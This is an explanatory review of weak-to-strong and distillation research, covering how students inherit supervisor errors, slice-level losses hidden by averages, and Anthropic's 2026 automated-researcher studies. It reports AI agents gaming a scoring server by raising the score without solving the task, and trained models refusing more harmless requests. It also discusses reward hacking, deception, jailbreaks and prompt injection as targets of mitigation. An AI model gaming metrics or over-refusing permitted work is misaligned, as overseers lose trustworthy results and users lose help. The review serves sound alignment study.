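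Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that distillation made a language model fairer at detecting hate speech. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognize toxic posts, with and without distillation from the larger BERT. They measured the largest difference between groups in either the share of toxic posts caught or the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. At one of the settings that spread BERT's probabilities more evenly, distillation cut this difference from 6.4 to 3.0 points for race and from 4.8 to 1.3 for gender, and accuracy rose slightly.

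The gap between groups can narrow without any improvement for the worst-off group. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compared distilled versions of the speech recognizer Whisper with their teachers. Demographic gaps narrowed in 21 of 27 comparisons, but the distilled models performed worse for every group.

### How students inherit confident mistakes

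To find out why distillation hurt some classes, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the 100 classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten bands by the teacher's accuracy. For each test image they calculated a margin, the probability the model gave to the right class minus the highest probability it gave to any wrong one. A model that gives 20% to the right class and 70% to a wrong one has a margin of −0.5. The teacher's average margin was negative in five of the ten bands, so the teacher was often confidently wrong in these classes. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those bands, and it gave less probability to the right answer in all ten.

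The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If it learns to do so on new images too, it will reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and confident mistakes will push it strongly toward the wrong label. But imitation alone can't explain why the student did worse than the teacher. The teacher may have classified a few unusual examples of each rare class correctly, and the student may have got them wrong because it learned the teacher's general pattern.

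*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) separates inherited errors from new ones. A large language model labeled names in text, and a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, learned from those labels. When the smaller model missed a name altogether, the large model had also made an error at that place 79% of the time. When the smaller model gave a name the wrong type, such as calling a person a place, the large model had also made an error there only 55% of the time. The remaining 21% and 45% were new errors, made where the large model had been right, and only new errors can make a student model less accurate than the model that labeled its training data.

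Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found inherited weaknesses in a safety-relevant task. They used Qwen2.5 language models to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, then trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on those labels. Both the annotator and the student did worst on the rarer classes. With true labels, RoBERTa reached 91.1% accuracy and a macro-F1, which weights every class equally, of 75.2%. With labels from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 83.9% and macro-F1 was 56.5%. The larger fall in macro-F1 means the damage was concentrated in rare classes. However, the loss was not hidden, because overall accuracy fell too. The baseline was also a model trained on true labels rather than the annotator.

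Lu and Smith then replaced Qwen's least certain labels with true ones, but macro-F1 recovered only to 61.4% and accuracy fell slightly. When they instead prompted Qwen several times with different examples and replaced the labels that changed, macro-F1 rose to 74.1%. A model's stated uncertainty evidently misses some of its errors, and Lukasik and colleagues saw student models inherit the confident ones.

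### Correcting the labels

Lukasik and colleagues proposed giving the teacher less weight on classes where it performs badly. Their method, AdaAlpha, replaces the single weight α with one for each class. For each held-out image of a class, it subtracts the teacher's average probability for the wrong answers from its probability for the right answer. The mean of these differences is the weight for that class. If the mean is negative, the student learns that class from the true labels alone. A related method, AdaMargin, penalizes the student more for mistaking a hard class for an easy one, but training with it failed on two of the long-tailed datasets.

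On long-tailed CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha raised accuracy on the worst ten classes from 0.87% under ordinary distillation to 4.2%, and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. On ImageNet it recovered most of the accuracy lost on the worst ten classes, but it did not help on the hundred worst classes of long-tailed ImageNet. When the researchers shuffled AdaAlpha's weights among the classes of ordinary CIFAR-100, worst-ten accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. The benefit therefore depended on relying less on the teacher for the right classes, which supports the explanation that the teacher's mistakes were causing harm.

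These remedies require knowing the groups in advance and having true labels to measure how well the teacher does on each one. In the experiments the groups were the classes, so the true labels also identified the groups. A hidden slice within a class would get the same weight as the rest of the class.

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, developed a correction that doesn't need group labels. The teacher labels all the data, including the few examples that already have true labels. The student then minimizes

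loss = T + λ × (P − Q)

where T is the loss on the true labels, P is the loss on the pseudo-labels of the unlabelled data, and Q is the loss on the pseudo-labels of the examples that also have true labels. If both sets of examples come from the same population, P and Q are equal on average, whatever mistakes the teacher makes. The teacher's bias therefore cancels out and leaves the true-label loss as the target. The extra terms are useful because an accurate teacher reduces the random variation that comes from having few true labels.

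The weight λ determines how much the student relies on the teacher. Its ideal value is close to 1 when the teacher is accurate and unlabelled data are plentiful, about 0.5 when the teacher's errors add as much variation to the training signal as the data do, and close to 0 when the teacher is very poor. Nobody knows these quantities beforehand, so the method adjusts λ during training.

In a test with synthetic data, the teacher was perfect on 80% of cases and biased on the rest. Each student received 20 true labels and 1,000 pseudo-labels. A student trained in the ordinary way did well on the larger group, but on the smaller one it did worse than a model trained only on the true labels. The corrected student tended to do best on the smaller group, especially when the bias was large. Another experiment involved estimating people's ages from photographs, with a teacher that had seen few faces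 of people under 30. Training on its pseudo-labels again did worse than using only the roughly 700 true labels, and the correction did better. On CIFAR-10, with the images of dogs, cats and deer corrupted, the corrected student had the highest accuracy both overall and on those three classes.

The correction depends on how well the sample of true labels represents the data. A group that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, which would then contain no evidence of the teacher's mistakes on that group. The guarantee also applies to the average loss, and one value of λ is used for all the data, so predictions for a small group could still get worse. Shoham and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same population, which may not hold if people can label only the easier cases.

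### When the student is stronger than the label source

The quality of a supervisor's labels varies between groups regardless of which student learns from them, so that part of the 2021 findings should carry over to weak-to-strong training. How much of the error reaches the student depends on the student. In theoretical work on linear models, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) finds that a student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that a stronger student can remove a teacher's random noise but cannot make up for what the teacher is structurally unable to learn. Random mistakes in a slice should therefore matter less than they did for Zhu and colleagues' models, but systematic mistakes may matter just as much, or more, because a stronger model can represent more of the patterns behind them.

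A student may also disagree with its teacher more often when their capabilities differ greatly. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that distilled students mostly agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often disagreed on unfamiliar data, and that agreement rose as the two models became closer in size. The teachers in that study were the larger models and generally did better. Students that disagree with their teachers can also improve on them. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025), students trained on a teacher's translations did better than the teacher on the examples with the poorest original translations. Liu and colleagues show that when the student is stronger, the balance between corrections and new mistakes can also depend on how common each group is in the two models' training data.

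Errors also enter training differently in distillation and weak supervision. A large distillation teacher usually labels nearly all its training images correctly, so its errors appear mainly on new images, and the student may have the true labels as well. A weak supervisor's errors are in the training labels, and often the student has no true labels, so AdaAlpha would have none to fall back on. The correction by Shoham and colleagues needs only a small trusted sample and does not require the student to be weaker than the teacher. However, they tested it on linear models and an image network, not on a language model stronger than its supervisor.

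## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Unlike the studies of pseudo-labels and distillation, Burns and colleagues tested students far more capable than their supervisors. They used language models from the GPT-4 family, all with the same general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. None had been trained as an assistant.

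### How the experiments worked

For each language task, the researchers split the training data in half. A small model learned from the true labels in the first half and then predicted labels for the second half. The student, a larger model, trained on those predictions, while the ceiling model trained on true labels. The researchers then scored all three models against true labels on a separate test set. They used the same steps for three kinds of task.

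The first group of tasks came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, such as an 80% chance of "yes".

The second task was to find the first move in the solution to a chess puzzle. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.

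The third task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of several replies a person would prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses its scores to train an assistant. The data were OpenAI's comparisons for ChatGPT. This task is the closest to a safety application, because an assistant can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. However, Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant with it.

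### Plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: median up from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
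| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 for some closely matched pairs | A chain of models, each labelling data for the next larger one |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences: up by 0.1 to 0.2 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old and Anthropic's automated researchers reported higher ones in 2026.

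The confidence loss is an addition to the training objective that lets the student trust its own answers. The ordinary objective penalizes the student for giving low probability to the weak label. The new one replaces that label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is the supervisor's probability of "yes". The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set so that exactly half the examples in each training batch count as "yes". The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor. α rises to 0.5 over the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

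Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student favours "no", which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%. Even if the supervisor were certain of "yes", the target would be only 25%, so at this weight it is always closer to the student's rounded answer. That helps if the student is right, but if it is wrong, training makes it more confident in its mistake. The method is therefore riskiest on a slice where the supervisor is more accurate than the student.

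The cut-off may also cause problems with safety data. It splits answers evenly between "yes" and "no", which suits balanced tasks, but harmful requests may be rare. When the data is unbalanced, Burns and colleagues advise estimating the proportion of each answer from the supervisor's predictions, which would carry over any tendency the supervisor has to miss harmful requests.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. On some datasets it made little difference or lowered accuracy, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size.

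### Copied mistakes and new ones

The main language scores are medians over 22 tasks. The paper also plots each task separately, but replaces the task names with numbers for confidentiality. Readers therefore can't tell whether the four datasets that test ethical judgement were among the tasks that gained most or least.

The researchers also measured how often each student agreed with its supervisor, both when the supervisor was right and when it was wrong. For yes-or-no questions, these rates determine the student's gain:

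student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = (1 − a) × (1 − m) − a × (1 − r)

Here, *a* is the supervisor's accuracy, *r* is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats, and *m* is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats. The first term measures corrections and the second measures new mistakes. The equation also holds within any slice of the data.

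Under plain fine-tuning, students in many cases agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied more mistakes than they introduced. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though all were trained to imitate it. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on a yes-or-no task means the student corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

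These figures don't show where the new mistakes fell. In an invented example, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student repeats 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Corrections add 12 points and new mistakes subtract 3.5, so the student's accuracy is 78.5%. If all the new mistakes fall in a slice that makes up a tenth of the data, and the corrections are spread evenly, the student's accuracy on that slice is 47%, compared with the supervisor's 70%. The overall agreement rates would be the same if the new mistakes were spread evenly too.

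### Learning the supervisor's errors

Students often overfitted to the weak labels, learning the supervisor's errors along with the task. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before one full pass through the training set. Stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.05. On the language tasks, the gain would have been 0.15 over training to the end and 0.10 over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. But finding the peak requires true labels. The peak in average accuracy may also come too late for a slice where the supervisor's errors are easy to learn.

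Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by making artificial weak labels with the same overall accuracy but different kinds of errors. When they flipped labels at random in a simplified experiment, the student did much better than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student improved little on them. In the extreme case, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 because the student could repeat that answer. The researchers warn that future models may be very good at predicting human judgements, and so may copy human errors more readily than the students in these experiments copied the errors of small models.

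One set of artificial labels was wrong on the longest prompts and right on all the others. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. They could not do worse than the labels on the long prompts, because every label there was wrong. They could have done worse only on shorter prompts, perhaps those just below the cut-off, if they applied the pattern too widely. The paper reports PGR for each whole dataset, not separately for long and short prompts.

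### The slice results that are missing

The paper's closest result to a slice analysis comes from an experiment with correct labels. The researchers trained models only on easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. The training raised accuracy on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, which are hard for most human players, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. The overall gain hid this lack of improvement, but the cause was a gap in the training data rather than a supervisor's errors.

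When supervisors were much smaller than their students, student models fine-tuned on weak labels for chess puzzles sometimes did worse overall than the same models without fine-tuning. The paper does not report which puzzles were responsible. It also does not break down any language task by subject or difficulty when comparing a student with its weak supervisor. The reward-modelling data came from several datasets, but the paper does not separate the results by dataset or by whether a conversation involved potential harm.

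In a side experiment on ImageNet, an old image classifier called AlexNet supervised more modern networks. The best student reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 56.6%. Here too, the paper gives no accuracies for individual classes, although Lukasik and colleagues had found two years earlier that distillation could raise average accuracy on ImageNet while lowering it on the worst classes. The OpenAI experiments therefore show average gains but leave open whether performance fell on some subgroups. Burns and colleagues do compare their setting to removing bias from a model when nobody knows in advance what the bias is.

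### The misfit theorem

Why should a student do better than its labels at all? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical answer for tasks where the model predicts a number. They measure error as the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels, and prove that

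student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to match the weak labels.

The theorem requires the set of functions available to the student to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. This holds when training adjusts only a model's final linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and the student must find the function in the set closest to the weak labels. A second version of the theorem allows the true function to lie slightly outside the set and the training data to be finite, but adds error terms.

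The proof is short. For one example, let w be the weak label, s the student's prediction and y the truth. Then

(w − y)² = (s − y)² + (w − s)² + 2(w − s)(s − y)

Averaged over all the data, the left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit. The average of the last term can't be negative, which we can show by moving the student's predictions a tiny step towards the truth. By convexity, the student could also have made these new predictions. They can't be closer to the weak labels, because the student already has the closest function available to it. But if the last term had a negative average, a small enough step would bring the predictions closer to the weak labels, which is a contradiction.

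Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost equal to the misfit on synthetic data. They also found that gain tracked misfit in models that predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, though the match was not exact. On one dataset, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error gave 0.90, but the best student's error was 1.07.

When the researchers swapped the two models so that the better one supervised the worse one, misfit corresponded to a loss rather than a gain. A supervisor's value therefore depends on the student, and disagreement between them is a good sign only if the student represents the task well. A student may represent most of the data better than its supervisor does but one slice worse.

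*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. It also partly relaxes the convexity requirement by considering weighted averages of several strong models. The extended result, like the original, concerns overall performance.

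### Why the theorem does not protect a slice

An invented example meets all the conditions of the original theorem, yet the student does worse than its supervisor on one slice of the data. Suppose the truth is 0 everywhere, and the supervisor answers 1 on 90% of cases and 0 on the other 10%. The student can learn only a constant, a single number that it predicts for every case. The set of constants is convex and contains the truth. The constant closest to the weak labels is their mean, 0.9, so the student is off by 0.9 on the 10% of cases that the supervisor labeled correctly.

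| | Share of data | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor answers 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Supervisor answers 0 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The average error falls from 0.90 to 0.81, exactly the gain the theorem guarantees. But on the 10% slice where the supervisor was perfect, the error rises from 0 to 0.81.

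The proof does not hold for the slice because the student is the closest match to the weak labels only over the data as a whole. The theorem rules out a negative average for the product (w − s)(s − y), but the product can still be negative in one part of the data. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the large group and −0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81 in the slice. Weighted by group size, these values become 0.081 and −0.081, which sum to zero.

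If the student could learn a separate constant for each group, the theorem would apply to each group separately. But the student would then learn 1 for the large group and 0 for the slice, copying the supervisor exactly, and the average gain would disappear. In this example, restricting the student to a single constant both improves its average performance and harms the slice.

Squared error can fall without accuracy rising. If a classifier turned every prediction above 0.5 into a "1", the student would be wrong every time, whereas the supervisor was right on 10% of cases.

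### One class gains while another loses

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a separate error bound for each class. The bounds also apply to smaller groups whose examples all have the same true label.

The theory depends on which examples are neighbours, such as two sentences that paraphrase each other. Suppose a mislabelled sentence has many correctly labelled paraphrases. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't reproduce the wrong label without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it will tend to correct the label. For a group where the supervisor's error rate is α, the bound is

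student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αN ÷ (1 − 2α)

D is the share of the group on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and N is the share on which the student's answer changes between neighbours. The number c measures how well the correctly labelled examples are connected to the mislabelled ones, and a large c makes correction more likely. The bound requires α to be below one half, so it offers no guarantee for a slice that the supervisor mostly gets wrong.

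Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it used it less often. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The table covers the reviews that the rule could label.

| | c | Supervisor's error | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
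|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. They guaranteed an improvement on negative reviews but not on positive ones, and the student did slightly worse than the rule on positive reviews. The average error would still have fallen unless more than 78% of the labelled reviews were positive.

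This compares one student with its own weak supervisor on each part of the data, which the OpenAI paper does not do. But the loss is only two points, and the student's errors are the worst from five training runs, so a typical run may have shown no loss. The slice is also an entire class that anyone would think to check, and a two-word rule is a much cruder supervisor than a small language model.

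### Overlap density

In the film-review example, correction depended on links between examples the supervisor got right and ones it got wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes that such links come from examples that contain both easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both.

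The supervisor labels these overlapping examples well by using the easy pattern. Because the hard pattern appears with reliable labels, the student learns how it relates to them. The student can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, on which the supervisor does little better than chance. Training directly on those examples would teach the student much less, because their labels are unreliable.

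Suppose a small model recognizes dangerous requests by explicit words such as "poison", while a larger model trained on its labels can also understand coded language. If some requests contain both explicit words and a code, the larger model can learn that the code signals danger. The weak labels provide little reliable evidence about a code that never appears with explicit words.

Slices whose examples have a hard pattern that rarely or never overlaps with an easy one should therefore be among those that gain least. A dataset can have a high overlap density as a whole even if a particular slice has no overlap. The bound that Shin and colleagues prove for hard examples, which builds on the theory of Lang and colleagues, guarantees an improvement only if the mislabelled hard examples are connected to correctly labelled overlapping ones.

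The other slice consists of examples with only easy patterns. The supervisor already labels these well, so the student has little to gain and can lose accuracy because of errors elsewhere in the training data. In this simple model, the student is more likely to do worse than the supervisor on this slice than on a hard one, where the supervisor is already close to guessing.

A synthetic experiment with 100 easy-only examples, 100 hard-only examples and a growing number of overlapping ones supported these predictions. Most of the improvement came on hard-only examples. On easy-only examples, the student was at first less accurate than its supervisor but approached the supervisor's accuracy as overlap increased. On overlapping examples, it also started out less accurate but eventually surpassed the supervisor.

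Shin and colleagues then tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Real examples don't come marked as easy or hard, so the team classed the examples the supervisor was least confident about as hard-only, and the remaining examples most similar to those as overlapping. They built training sets with different proportions of overlapping examples. The student's accuracy generally rose with that proportion, both on these datasets and on nine others with a different kind of supervisor. Where overlapping examples were scarce or hard to identify, the student could do worse than its supervisor.

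This method classed about 55% of the training examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as hard-only, compared with 18% for SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. The safety-related data may therefore contain many more cases where the weak labels are unreliable. But the method relies on the supervisor's confidence, so it will not class a slice as hard if the supervisor is confidently wrong about it. On the real datasets, the researchers measured the student's accuracy only over the whole test set, so the evidence for the prediction about which slices gain least comes from the synthetic experiment.

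They also suggest collecting more data from whichever source has the highest overlap density, which in some tests raised accuracy faster than sampling sources at random. A developer who did this could end up with very little data from a source with low overlap, even if that source had the only examples of a rare and dangerous kind of request.

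## Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong research of 2026

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. They measured success by PGR, the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model that the student closes. The agents reached a far higher PGR than the researchers had by hand. The study tested weak-to-strong training directly, but it reports only one average per dataset. A second study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in August, used no weak labels but scored ten kinds of misbehaviour separately.

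### Nine agents and one score

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. In the main task, a model reads two replies to a user and picks the better one. The training data came from two collections of rated replies, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test data came from the same collections and from two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which were included to check whether the student could handle unfamiliar material.

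Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, including plain training on weak labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting idea, and they shared results on a forum. They could submit predictions to a scoring server any number of times, and it returned a PGR each time. Their best method reached 0.97, and the whole search cost about $18,000.

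Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The one that scored 0.93 has three steps:

1. It looks inside the student for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. This needs no labels, because a consistent preference should reverse when the two replies swap places. The direction doesn't show which end means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.
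2. It trains the student mainly on examples where this direction and the weak label agree.
3. It makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.

The final answer combines 16 students trained this way. The procedure has no safeguard for a subgroup where the direction points the wrong way and the supervisor is mostly right. In such a subgroup, the second step would discard many of the correct labels, and the third would reward the student for being consistently wrong.

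The other four methods also trust some labels more than others. One estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and relies on the student's judgement where the supervisor seems unreliable. Another keeps only half the training examples, favouring those that lie in dense regions of the student's representation and have weak labels that match their neighbours'. A rare slice probably lies in a sparse region, so this method could drop most of it. A third trains first on the supervisor's most confident labels, and the fourth softens the labels that the student learns least from. These methods make sense if unusual labels are usually wrong. Wen and colleagues don't report which kinds of example lost influence.

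A PGR of 0.97 limits how large a degraded slice can be. Suppose the ceiling model beats the supervisor by 20 points in every slice, and the student matches the ceiling model in all but one. Overall, the student is 0.6 points below the ceiling model. If the degraded slice is 10% of the data, the student is 6 points below the ceiling model there, but still 14 points above the supervisor. If it is 1% of the data, the student is 60 points below the ceiling model there and 40 points below the supervisor.

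### Other datasets and a production model

The researchers used two of the agents' methods to retrain models on two new tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code for correctness. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

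Each task had its own training run and score, so that loss was not hidden in an average. But the same cause could operate within a single dataset. If the chat data contained some questions about code, a method that relied on the student's own judgement might improve most answers but worsen the answers to those questions.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which they describe as within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet's preferences properly, since they asked only for a one-token choice between two replies. The technical write-up identifies the method as the one that estimates label errors, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial didn't test the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's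 announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless call the tested method the agents' "most effective".

### What a single average rewards

Neither the write-up nor the announcement reports separate results for subgroups within a dataset. Even the familiar and unfamiliar test data are combined into one PGR. Separate scores would have been easy to produce for code, where the familiar questions were easy to medium and the unfamiliar ones were harder. They also look possible for chat, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* lists factuality, mathematics and safety among the areas its 1,824 items cover. Comparing the supervisor and student on the safety items would directly test whether the student does worse than its supervisor on that subgroup.

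This matters more in an automated search than in a single experiment, because the search keeps whatever raises the score. A method that gains one point on 95% of cases can lose almost 19 points on the other 5% and still rank higher. The agents had no reason to prefer or avoid such a method, but over hundreds of hours of trials they had many chances to find one.

The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the task, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. This kind of search exploits whatever the score doesn't measure, which may be a flaw in the test or a small slice of the data. Adding unfamiliar test data is not enough to prevent this, since methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the unfamiliar questions.

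### Safety headroom closed

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the August study, gave agents ten separate problems. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing) and deception. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train a model of two to seven billion parameters. They could not use answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the model partly on its own outputs. The study had no weak supervisor, so its evidence comes only from a similar setting.

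Chen and colleagues score each method on three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark they calculate

headroom closed = (trained model − untrained model) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half its headroom. The formula resembles PGR, but it uses the model's own score before training instead of the supervisor's score, and a perfect score instead of the ceiling model's score.

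The researchers then take the geometric mean across benchmarks, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. Values of 80%, 80% and 5% have an ordinary mean of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the researchers set the total to zero, so a method can't offset a loss on one benchmark with a gain on another. In the sycophancy run, the winning method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on a second. Its total was only 26% because it closed less than a tenth of the headroom on the third.

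The totals ranged from the 26% above to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. Each total is the best of many attempts, about 150 in a typical run, so luck inflates it somewhat. But on all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues ran one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark to check whether several benchmarks were necessary. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom there and 69.4% on the usual held-out benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The mean of the four is a gain of 32.6%, which hides the trained model's loss on one of them. However, this result comes from a single run, and the baseline is the untrained model. Three larger teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, produced a similar pattern. On the refusal benchmarks each team had not seen,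 the average change was close to zero because one score rose and two fell.

A small positive total score can also be misleading. For deception, one of the lowest-ranked methods with a positive score produced a model that was rated 8.1 out of 10 for dishonesty when another AI system tested it in open-ended conversations, up from 7.5 before training.

### Whether fixing one failure worsened another

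The ten separate runs can't answer this, because each measured only the failure it was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two more searches that scored ten kinds of harm together, on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. An AI auditor held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained model, and a judge rated every kind of harm. The score was

share of the ten that improved × geometric mean of headroom closed on those that improved

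If nine of the ten improve by 30% each and the other gets worse, the score is 27% no matter how large the decline is. The researchers therefore added a separate rule that rejected any model with a statistically significant decline on even one of the ten.

That rule rejected only two of the 340 models scored in the GLM search and none of the 227 in the Qwen search. 116 of the GLM models and 141 of the Qwen models improved on all ten kinds of harm. Harmful uplift, meaning practical help with causing harm, got worse most often, in 135 GLM models and 51 Qwen models. Many of these declines may be noise, since about half the models would appear to get worse on this measure if training had no effect. The results are evidence against large trade-offs among these ten harms, but small ones remain possible.

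The main drawback was that models refused more harmless requests. The researchers rejected 73 GLM models, 69 of them for this reason. The table compares the best accepted model with the highest-scoring rejected one.

| Headroom closed | Best accepted | Highest-scoring, rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% | +55.8 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% | +47.8 |
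| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% | +44.5 |
| Harmful uplift | 9.4% | 43.2% | +33.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% | +31.2 |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% | +25.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% | +23.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 14.2% | 30.2% | +16.0 |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% | +6.0 |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% | −6.9 |
| Combined score | 21.6% | 48.0% | +26.4 |

The rejected model has more than twice the accepted model's combined score but did worse on child safety. Both models did better than the untrained model on child safety, so it counts as a degraded slice only if the accepted model is the baseline.

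### The cost to other abilities

In the ten separate runs, agents had to preserve three general abilities: knowledge, arithmetic word problems and following precise instructions. Anthropic summarized the outcome as improvement "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows that instruction-following fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Arithmetic fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and 5 in the social-bias run, while knowledge held steady or rose in eight runs.

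These models passed because the test rejected a method only if the decline was statistically clear, which on 200 to 300 questions means a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten runs. No single fall proves much, but all ten together would be an unlikely coincidence, even given that the runs share only five untrained models. In a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

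They also tried a setup closer to weak-to-strong supervision, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet took about 60 hours to find a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It built the data from templates and public datasets, so its own judgements were not used as labels. The main comparison is again a single number, although the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures.

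### Named failures and unnamed ones

With ten scores, a reader can see that sycophancy improved much less than deception, which a single combined PGR would have hidden. The geometric mean and the rule against declines also change what the agents search for, because a method that makes one of the named failures worse no longer wins. The April study could have adopted both measures by scoring each area of its test data separately.

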